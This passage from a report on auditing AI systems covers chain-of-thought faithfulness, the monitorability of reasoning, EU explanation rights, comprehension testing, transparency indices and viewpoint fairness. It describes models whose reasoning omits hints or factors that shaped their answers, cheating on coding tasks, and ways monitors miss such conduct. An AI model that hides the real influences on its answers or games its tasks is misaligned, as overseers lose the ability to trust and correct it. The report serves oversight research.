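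A changed answer also does not show that the reasoning is complete, because a chain of thought can determine the answer while leaving out a hint that shaped the chain. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) discusses two studies of reasoning in several languages that seem to disagree but can both be right. One found that answers to maths problems depended more on the chain of thought outside English, which seems to indicate greater faithfulness. The other found that nearly all the chains failed to mention misleading hints. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could judge the reasoning faithful or unfaithful, depending on which test it was.

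### Predicting answers to variant questions

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this into a test called counterfactual simulatability, in which someone reads an explanation and infers how the model would answer a different question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

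Mayne and colleagues ran a large version of this test in 2026, with 18 models from families such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no judgements about realistic cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave, and explained each judgement. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a similar case, which differed from the original in at most two details. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

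gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The explanations were therefore useful, but even the best ones corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Part of the shortfall arises because some models answer inconsistently, so their answers can't be predicted perfectly. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest possible gain was about 78%, while the actual gain was about 36%.

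Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues ran a check that may be the most informative comparison. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models, and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5. They see the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That seems right, but the comparison also shows that most of the gain comes from information any capable model could have supplied by guessing at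 sensible reasons. The difference of two to four points is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than the total gain.

The test suits yes-or-no decisions, such as eligibility for housing support, much better than essays. A reader who knows that a news summary "should include the key event" can guess its subject but not its wording. It also matters whether the predictors are people or language models. Mayne and colleagues used language models, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used people as well. An auditor would need to include people before concluding that an explanation helps users.

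### Detecting a known property of the behaviour

Monitorability is whether a reader can use a model's reasoning to find out something specific, such as whether the model cheated on a task. For some purposes, this matters more than whether the reasoning is a true account. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model.

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and the company now reports results from it for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the design. In an intervention test, the auditor adds something, such as a hint, and the monitor must determine whether it influenced the answer. In a process test, the problem has few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor must identify the steps taken. In an outcome test, the auditor knows from the output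 whether the model did something, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor must infer it. OpenAI runs each test with three kinds of monitor: one is given only the chain of thought, another only the actions and final answer, and a third everything.

The score combines sensitivity, the share of real cases that the monitor catches, with specificity, the share of innocent cases that it clears. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of the tests, scores outcome tests by the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product. OpenAI reports the product itself. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85, by the first method and 0.72 by the second. If only 5% of runs involved cheating, a monitor that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time but would score zero by either method because its sensitivity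 is zero.

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor from its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains, some of them empty, that omit or weaken the evidence. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, but it remained in a test of whether a patient's opinion affects answers to health questions. In that test, the opinion shifted the answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. An auditor would have missed this by scoring only the chain of thought, or by assuming that it always reveals more than the final answer.

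The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so either can cause it to fall. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three causes. The chain of thought may omit the information, it may express it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. OpenAI's manual checks found examples of such misreading. In a test of whether Astra asked for confirmation before acting, most of its apparent failures were mismatches between the monitor and the grader that supplied the correct answers.

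An auditor shouldn't offer a good monitorability score as proof of faithfulness, or the reverse, because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a chain of thought may contain useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because their reasoning omits key factors.

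### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that critics of chain of thought set too high a standard. METR compares the chain to a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write down what it can work out in a single step, but if a task is too complex for that, it has to use the scratchpad, and its reasoning will be visible there.

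To test this, METR repeated Anthropic's cue experiments with harder clues. It used maths problems with numerical answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues were simple, and others were puzzles themselves. METR called a chain of thought strictly faithful if it acknowledged the clue, and faithful in a relaxed sense if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In 21,272 runs where the model needed to reason in order to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. A separate monitor that did not see the clue correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that did not.

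These results are strong but have limits. The models mostly ignored the clues until METR wrote a prompt to make them use the clues, and METR worried that this prompt might also have made them mention the clues more. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, all now well behind the frontier. And if the behaviour is rare, even a specificity of 96.2% can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the monitor would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 runs that had not used one, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

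Bürger and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. They asked small open-weight models to diagnose thyroid conditions from details such as age, sex and laboratory results, then removed one detail at a time. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the chain could not be a justification for an answer the model already had. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct diagnoses, and a note about a thyroxine query influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never treated either as a factor.

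Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model used the chain for the rest of the diagnosis and took the patient's sex into account only at the end. They took chains written without this detail and inserted it at the point where the model had settled on its answer. For sex, this produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have worked through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

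The two findings are compatible because METR's complex clues took several steps to work out, whereas a patient's sex can influence a judgement without a separate reasoning step. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when a factor requires enough separate reasoning. METR's argument is therefore reassuring mainly about elaborate behaviour, such as planning a deception. It is much less reassuring about whether a claimant's sex or a user's apparent politics affected an answer, because the model doesn't need to work anything out to be influenced by them. METR's monitor also caught most uses of simple clues, but those were in solutions to problems that the model could not otherwise solve, whereas a biased eligibility decision may look much like an unbiased one.

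The sceptics' evidence also has a milder reading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) finds that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, meaning that some chains of thought leave things out without giving a false account. The distinction matters if the auditor is judging whether a model deceives people, but it matters less to a claimant if the omitted factor decided her case.

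### When outsiders see only a summary

Most of the tests on chains of thought assume that the auditor can read the original text, but the public cannot do so for many leading models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers, explains that no setting in the API returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but newer models return no reasoning text by default. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while customers who wanted the same from Claude 4 models had to ask their account team.

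Companies have reasons for showing summaries instead of raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But summaries make an outside auditor's work considerably harder. If a cue is missing from a summary, the auditor cannot tell whether the model omitted it or the summariser cut it. A clear summary is little evidence that the original was readable, and a monitorability score based on summaries partly measures the summariser. Alteration tests also become impossible, or nearly so. Developers send Claude's reasoning back to Anthropic during a long conversation, but the server reconstructs the original from an encrypted copy and, where the text was omitted, ignores anything the developer writes in its place.

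The auditor could instead rely on the company's own results, but these have been incomplete and hard to check. Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three reported how much access to the chain of thought improves monitoring, but none published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The companies also defined and measured faithfulness differently and relied mostly on private tests, so outsiders could not repeat or easily compare the results. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw reasoning to qualified third parties under agreed terms, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

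An auditor without such an agreement can still test the explanation that users see. For the benefits chatbot, the auditor can add a cue or change a fact in the claimant's message, check whether the written reply accounts for any change in the answer, and test whether people who read the reply can predict the next decision. These tests don't require the hidden text. They can't establish how the chatbot reasoned, but an outsider can use them to test the agency's promise to claimants that the answer would depend on the reasons in the reply.

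## How can explanations given to the people affected be checked?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to the person who receives it. If the benefits agency sent a refused claimant a list of 40 variables and their exact weights, the list might fully explain the decision, but she probably couldn't tell from it whether to appeal. So an auditor also has to check whether people can obtain an explanation, understand it and act on it.

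### What EU law counts as an explanation

In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she tried to find out why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that implied very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. An expert for the Austrian court thought she needed much more information, including the mathematical formula and the value it assigned to each fact about her.

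The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The explanation is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

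Dun & Bradstreet argued that any further details were a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which staff take part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. It probably would not cover a chatbot that only gives claimants information, but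 it might well apply if a caseworker used the chatbot's output to reject a claim.

Article 13 protects claimants less directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems to supply clear instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Caseworkers who can't interpret an output would struggle to explain it to claimants.

Articles 13 and 86 apply from different dates. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most duties on high-risk systems. The reasons given in its text on EUR-Lex are that technical standards and national authorities were late. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The Omnibus did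 not postpone Article 86, so on its wording the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and the GDPR is the safer source of audit criteria until then.

### Turning the duties into checks

None of these rules comes with a test, but an auditor could break them into items like the following.

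| Duty | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The explanation is easily accessible (GDPR) | Volunteers who have received decisions ask for explanations, and the auditor records how many get one and how long it takes |
| It identifies the personal data used (GDPR) | The data it names match the data about that person in the system's logs |
| It describes what the system actually did (GDPR) | Changing a named fact in a test case changes the result as the explanation implies |
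| It is concise and intelligible (GDPR) | Readers similar to the people affected can work out what would change the result |
| Disputed trade secrets go to an authority or court (GDPR) | For each item withheld on this ground, the company can show that it handed the item over |
| It covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The explanation states what the system recommended and what staff did with the recommendation, and the case file agrees |
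| The organisation using the system can interpret its output (Article 13) | Caseworkers who have only the instructions interpret sample outputs correctly, including some that the instructions warn are unreliable |

An outsider could check whether people can get an explanation and understand it using only volunteers, but most of the other checks require the company's records. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK would have failed the check on what the system actually did, no matter how clear the wording.

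*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act should enable people to spot breaches of the Act itself, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. BEUC also wants an organisation that refuses to explain to give its reasons within a short, fixed time, and warns that without official guidelines the right could become purely formal. Auditors could easily check whether refusals met the deadline. It seems less realistic to expect a letter to reveal biased data, and the extra detail could make the letter harder for the claimant to follow.

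### Testing whether people understand

To check intelligibility, the auditor needs a comprehension test. For the benefits chatbot, it could work like this:

1. Recruit people who resemble claimants, show them all the same refusal, and assign them at random to three groups. One group gets no explanation, another gets the chatbot's explanation, and the third gets a text of the same length that repeats the refusal without giving a reason.
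2. Ask everyone to predict the decision in a new case, or to pick from a list the change that would have reversed the refusal.
3. Put the new or altered case to the chatbot to find the right answer.
4. Compare the share of right answers in each group.
5. Ask separately how well people think they understood the decision and how far they would trust the chatbot.

Suppose 200 people in each group answer one question, and 45% are right with no explanation, 49% with the empty text and 62% with the real explanation. The share of correct answers is 17 percentage points higher with the real explanation than with none, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With only 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 19 points, and the auditor could not rule out luck.

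The group without an explanation is essential because people already know that savings and income affect benefits, so many will guess correctly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that prediction tests assume people can't get the answers from knowledge of the subject. In that study, participants tried to predict an AI's decision in 20 cases from the explanations alone. The researchers withheld the decisions because seeing them would have given participants the answers.

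Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, ran a comprehension test with 236 people, using an AI model that estimated house prices. They split the participants into four groups. The control group got no explanation, and a second group saw scores for how much each feature of the house affected the estimate. The other two groups got counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the house would have produced a different estimate. One of these groups saw a single altered version of the house, and the other saw a range of values for each feature.

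Participants first saw a house's details, the AI's estimate and, if their group received one, an explanation, and guessed the true price. They then saw only a house's details and tried to predict the AI's estimate. Finally, they chose for each house whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. None of the groups with explanations was significantly better than the control group at predicting the AI's estimates. Yet people who had seen the ranges chose to rely on the AI significantly more often than the control group, at least when they could see all ten details of the house.

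Röber and colleagues still conclude that ranges improve understanding, because people who saw them guessed the true price more accurately in the first stage. This seems to be weak evidence, since participants could see the AI's estimate and generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. Someone who copied the estimate more often would have guessed better without understanding it. The study found no effect on prediction, but with groups of about 59 people it could easily have missed a small one.

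The single-change explanations are close to what the EU court suggested for credit profiles, but in this study they made no significant difference to understanding or reliance. A company could follow the court's suggestion in good faith without improving people's understanding. An auditor should therefore test whether the explanation itself works, rather than assume that a recommended format does.

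Other studies also suggest that trust is a poor guide to understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that visual, rule-based and ordinary-language explanations all raised overall trust scores, but not participants' ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was. In *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), only 17 of the 46 people who received an explanation of a contact-tracing app scored 70% or more on comprehension questions, and those who understood it better were no more likely to trust the app. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased both trust and "perceived understanding", which is participants' opinion of their own understanding. An auditor shouldn't accept that opinion in place of a comprehension score.

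The idea of including an empty text comes from research on placebo explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent explanations of household energy forecasts on two language models that are now old, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The explanations did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' confidence, and the placebo comparison indicated that this came from the presence of text rather than its content. Models given an explanation also seemed worse at noticing when a forecast was unreliable because the input was abnormal. The study can't establish how claimants would react, since it didn't test people. Its design is still worth copying, because without a placebo group an auditor can't tell whether an explanation informs people or merely reassures them.

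No rule specifies a pass mark. The EU court requires that the person affected can understand the explanation, but the court did not say how an auditor should judge one that 62% of readers can use. Somebody has to choose a threshold and defend it, as with the minimum scores for the benefits chatbot.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

A comprehension test covers the explanations of a single system, while the best-known transparency scores count what companies have disclosed. One of these, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team writes the indicators, selects companies, gathers and scores information, and works with the companies to clarify their practices.

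Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and with what effects. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. A company gets a point for each indicator it meets. Two are especially relevant to transparent reasoning. One is whether the company discloses the default system prompt for at least one channel through which it offers the model. The other is whether users can see the model's intermediate text, such as its chain of thought.

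According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own models, and the team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

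The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but scores from different years are not directly comparable because the method changed. Much of the 2024 rise came from letting companies submit information they had not previously made public. In 2025 the team added companies and rewrote many indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several indicators became harder to meet. These changes may also account for part of the sharp falls in some companies' scores between 2024 and 2025, including Meta's drop of 29 points and OpenAI's of 14. When a company stops disclosing particular facts, that is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total of 66 was among the highest.

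A newer review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 organisations and looks only at how they document the effects of their models after release. It describes uneven progress, with organisations increasingly sharing information privately.

### Grading transparency for different people

The Index gives each company a single total, although a claimant and an accident investigator need different information. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, defines separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is essentially documentation with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask why the system just did something, and at level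 4 they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

The benefits agency could require one level for explanations to claimants and another for explanations to investigators. At level 4, a claimant could ask what would have happened if her savings had been lower, which is similar to what the EU court suggested. But the standard suits robots better than chatbots, because engineers have to build a robot's ability to answer such questions. A chatbot will already answer any "why" or "what if" question, whether or not the answer is true, so its level 4 grade means little without a test of faithfulness.

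### Do checklists reward paperwork?

A fair objection to checklists is that they reward a company for publishing documents even if nobody affected understands them. The Index has arguably become more open to this objection. In 2023 and 2024 it covered whether laypeople could understand a company's account of its model's risks, but the 2025 edition instead gives credit for disclosing a taxonomy of the risks the company considered. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which they take as a sign that scores depend heavily on effort. The formula that the Austrian expert wanted CK to have would score well on almost any checklist, yet the EU court held that a formula alone would not have been an adequate explanation.

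The usual reply is that auditors can verify documents. Two auditors will nearly always agree on whether a company has published a system prompt. Buyers can also demand documents before they sign a contract, as US rules on federal AI purchases require. Outsiders can also later show that a written statement is false. The Austrian court noticed the problem in CK's case because the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her did not fit the refusal. And some documents are for experts, so it does not matter much that a claimant can't read them.

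This is a good reason to collect documents, but a weaker reason to use them to measure whether people understand. An auditor can also verify a comprehension test by running the altered cases to get the right answers. Time isn't a decisive objection either, since the 2025 Index took its team a year and a survey of 600 volunteers should take far less. An auditor with both kinds of evidence should report them separately. If they were combined, a company could make up for an explanation that claimants can't follow by publishing its energy use.

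## What could fair treatment of viewpoints mean?

An auditor who tests explanations knows what a good result looks like, but people disagree about what counts as fair treatment of viewpoints. Suppose a city is debating a congestion charge. In a poll, 60% of residents support the charge, 30% would rather have more buses, and 10% want no change. A chatbot describing the debate could give the three views equal space, give more space to the popular ones, or give more to those that traffic research supports, and each choice would be fair by one standard but unfair by another.

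### Five standards

Giving every view equal space is attractive because the company doesn't have to judge which views are right or popular, and a new idea gets a proper hearing. The main problem is false balance, which makes a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one. If a programme on climate change gives a scientist and a denier ten minutes each, viewers may reasonably conclude that scientists are evenly split. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they thought the models of the time struggled to do this.

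Fair treatment could mean giving each view space in proportion to its public support. This shows users accurately what other people think, which keeps fringe views from looking mainstream, and an auditor can check it against a poll. But it tends to entrench majority views, because people rarely come to support a view they never hear. For example, a newspaper that followed this rule strictly in 1850 would have printed almost nothing in favour of votes for women.

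Weighting views by evidence or expert agreement makes most sense for factual questions. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe wants to know what the trials found, not how many people think it is safe. But most political disputes are partly about values. Traffic researchers can estimate how far a congestion charge would reduce traffic, but they can't determine from their expertise whether that is worth the cost to a cleaner who drives to work at night. Somebody also has to choose the experts, and each side may have its own.

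Fair treatment could mean even-handedness, which is giving equally good help to whoever asks. This standard suits chatbots because the user picks the view, so nobody has to decide how much space a view deserves. However, it doesn't cover what the chatbot should say when a user asks an open question. Taken literally, it also requires the chatbot to help as well with a false claim as with a true one, so the auditor still has to decide which pairs of requests are comparable.

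The last standard, no push beyond what users chose, suits feeds. If people follow mostly left-wing accounts, they see mostly left-wing posts, and the platform is at fault only if its software adds to the imbalance. The standard respects users' decisions and requires no opinion on the views themselves. But earlier recommendations helped shape those decisions. It is also unclear whether a click counts as a choice, because people click on many things they would never follow.

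### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot gives 50% of its space to the charge, 30% to buses and 20% to leaving things alone. To compare this with a standard, an auditor can add up the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total:

distance = ½ × sum of |actual share − share the standard requires|

The result is the fraction of the space that would have to move from one view to another to meet the standard exactly. (The auditor halves the total because each move counts twice, once for the view that loses space and once for the view that gains it.)

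The distance from the proportional standard is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. Under the equal standard, each view should get a third, so the distance is ½ × (0.167 + 0.033 + 0.133), or about 0.17. With a tolerance of 0.12, the chatbot passes the proportional standard and fails the equal one. The table adds three other chatbots.

| Space for charge / buses / no change | Distance from proportional (60/30/10) | Distance from equal (a third each) |
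|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The chatbot in the second row leaves out the smallest view and the original chatbot gives that view double its share, yet both are equally close to the proportional standard. An auditor who thinks silencing a minority is worse than over-representing it would need to add a rule, such as a minimum share for every view on the list.

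An evidence standard could produce a third verdict. If the case for leaving things alone rested on a claim that research had refuted, and so the standard gave that case no space, the original chatbot would be at least 0.20 away from the standard, however the standard divided the space among the other positions.

### Who lists the views?

These figures all depend on counting three views. Suppose the auditor notices that the charge's supporters are two camps of equal size, one that wants to spend the money on trains and one that wants to cut local taxes, and that the chatbot gives each camp 25% of its space. There are now four views, and each should get a quarter under the equal standard. The chatbot's distance from that standard falls from 0.17 to 0.05, so it passes even though its output is the same. Its distance from the proportional standard is still 0.10.

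The equal standard is easy to manipulate, because a camp can gain space by presenting itself as two camps. The proportional standard resists this trick, but it still depends on which options whoever writes the poll chooses to list.

Sorensen and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which views to include. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. An auditor could survey people, group similar answers together and keep those with enough support. But the auditor would have to choose a cut-off, and raising it from 5% to 15% would remove the residents who want no change. The two criteria can also conflict, because many people may believe something that the evidence contradicts. Sorensen and colleagues also allow for extra restrictions imposed from above, for example on safety grounds,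 and somebody has to decide on those too.

Small groups can also get onto the list by being loud. When Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, consulted on its Broadcasting Code, the safety charity RoSPA complained that "small but noisy groups" often got too much airtime. Ofcom replied that its definition of "due impartiality" would be a sufficient safeguard.

### What Ofcom counts

*Section five* of Ofcom's Code defines "due impartiality". Impartiality means not favouring one side over another, and "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. The Code states that this does not require equal time for every view. On major political controversies, a programme or set of clearly linked programmes must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight.

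Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) draws on several of the five standards. It applies the evidence standard in treating the basic science of human-caused global warming as broadly settled. It tells broadcasters that they need not always include an opposing view that conflicts with established fact or with "the established view of the majority". But it warns that an issue can be controversial even if most of the audience agrees about it. Reconciling these two points in a given case is a matter of judgement.

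Ofcom rarely counts how often a viewpoint appears. Its guidance says it will consider this across all of a station's programmes, but only under a rule that covers local radio and similar services. Even under that rule, airing a single viewpoint is not automatically a breach. For television and national radio, Ofcom looks at the context, including the audience's likely expectations and how a programme handles opposing views. For example, presenters may not bring in an opposing view merely to dismiss it. Measuring each side's airtime would not detect this, because a guest whom the presenter mocks may still get as much time as anyone else.

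Broadcasters decide how to achieve impartiality, but they are responsible for the result. In February 2024 the news channel GB News broadcast a programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered questions from a studio audience. The regulator Ofcom found that he had a "mostly uncontested platform" and fined the channel £100,000. According to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026), GB News argued that it had planned a series with other party leaders, and that Labour put its participation on hold after Ofcom announced its investigation. The High Court dismissed the challenge on 4 December 2026, and the judge said "There was no plan B." The court also refused permission to challenge the fine, according to a note from the chambers of barristers on both sides (Crane, 2026, *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*). GB News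 is considering an appeal.

Critics also accuse Ofcom of using its discretion too leniently. In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, Barnett (2026) objects that Ofcom lets politicians present "current affairs" programmes by distinguishing these from "news", a distinction he says is not in the law. He cites two former Ofcom executives who analysed a week of GB News evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day. When an MP raised such criticism in October, Ofcom's chair replied that he encouraged two of the critics to set up a left-wing version of GB News.

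His reply implies that a country can achieve balance across channels instead of within each one. French lawyers call this external pluralism, and a parliamentary hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale illustrates it with a newsstand, where readers can choose between titles. UK law instead applies the impartiality requirement to each service, as Barnett points out. Anyone auditing chatbots has to decide whether to expect each chatbot to be fair or only that users can choose among chatbots with different leanings.

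### What the French regulator counts

French regulation relies much more on counting. The audiovisual regulator, Arcom, monitors politicians' airtime and has explicit targets during elections. A witness at another Assemblée nationale hearing explained that candidates get strictly equal treatment during the official campaign, the two weeks before the vote. At other times the rule is "equity", which takes into account earlier election results, opinion polls and how active each campaign is. France therefore uses something close to the proportional standard and switches to the equal one just before people vote, when an advantage for the established parties might matter most.

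Counting politicians' airtime is fairly reliable, because two people with stopwatches should get similar totals. But it has poor validity as a measure of a channel's diversity of opinion, because a channel could give every party its exact share and fill the rest of the day with presenters and commentators who all agree.

Reporters sans frontières (RSF), a press freedom organisation, complained that the news channel CNews offered too little diversity of opinion. Arcom, France's broadcasting regulator, declined to act, saying it had to consider only politicians' airtime. On 13 February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against Arcom. According to the Conseil d'État's *Pluralism and independence*, the regulator must consider the views of everyone who takes part in a channel's programmes, including presenters, commentators and guests. The court gave Arcom six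 months to review the case and took no position on whether CNews had broken the law.

That July, Arcom (2024) adopted a new method for identifying a "clear and lasting imbalance" in the opinions expressed, based on the diversity of speakers, subjects and points of view. The assessment covers at least one month for rolling news channels and three months for other broadcasters. None of the three indicators has a numerical threshold, so Arcom has to judge what counts as clear and lasting.

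Four organisations asked Arcom to apply a more exact standard by ordering nine television channels and five radio stations to give each current of opinion speaking time in proportion to its weight in French society. The Conseil d’État ruled in July 2025 that Arcom had no power to do this, according to the court's *Pluralism in television and radio*. It also ruled that Arcom must assess the overall diversity of opinion without classifying individual speakers by their views. The ruling prevents a state agency from labelling commentators' politics, but it also rules out the most obvious way to make the assessment repeatable.

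In June 2026, Arcom found CNews in breach for the first time under the new method. Puremédias' *Un traitement univoque de l'actualité* (2026) reports that Arcom watched 168 hours of programmes, equivalent to a week of continuous broadcasting. Arcom found that a single current of opinion predominated on subjects such as security, immigration, Islam and the war in Ukraine, and formally ordered the channel to broaden its range of views or risk a fine. CNews disputes the findings and has announced an appeal, according to Satellifacts (2026). Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, says that requiring pluralism is not censorship.

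An auditor of AI systems could copy one part of Arcom's approach by classifying what people say about a subject instead of who they are. Unlike Arcom, a private auditor could publish its rules for classifying statements and have several people apply them separately. If those people often disagreed, readers would know how much of the finding depended on judgement.

### Three forms of pluralism

Broadcasting rules apply to a schedule that everyone can watch, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a language model could reflect disagreement.

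Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An auditor with a list of reasonable views can calculate recall, the share of listed views that appear in the answer, and precision, the share of views in the answer that are on the list. If the list has four views and the answer contains three of them plus one that isn't listed, both scores are 75%. These scores don't measure how much space each view gets, so an answer with three paragraphs on one view and a single clause on each of the others could score 100%. Developers can train models directly for Overton pluralism, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do so with a single small model.

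Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully take up a particular perspective when asked, such as a libertarian's or a Catholic's. It is related to equal help, because a model that can argue well for only one side will serve some users badly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the model's answer must represent the perspective accurately, not just change in response to the request. A caricature of a libertarian would fail this test, and an auditor could ask libertarians to judge whether an answer is accurate. Developers must also decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

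Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

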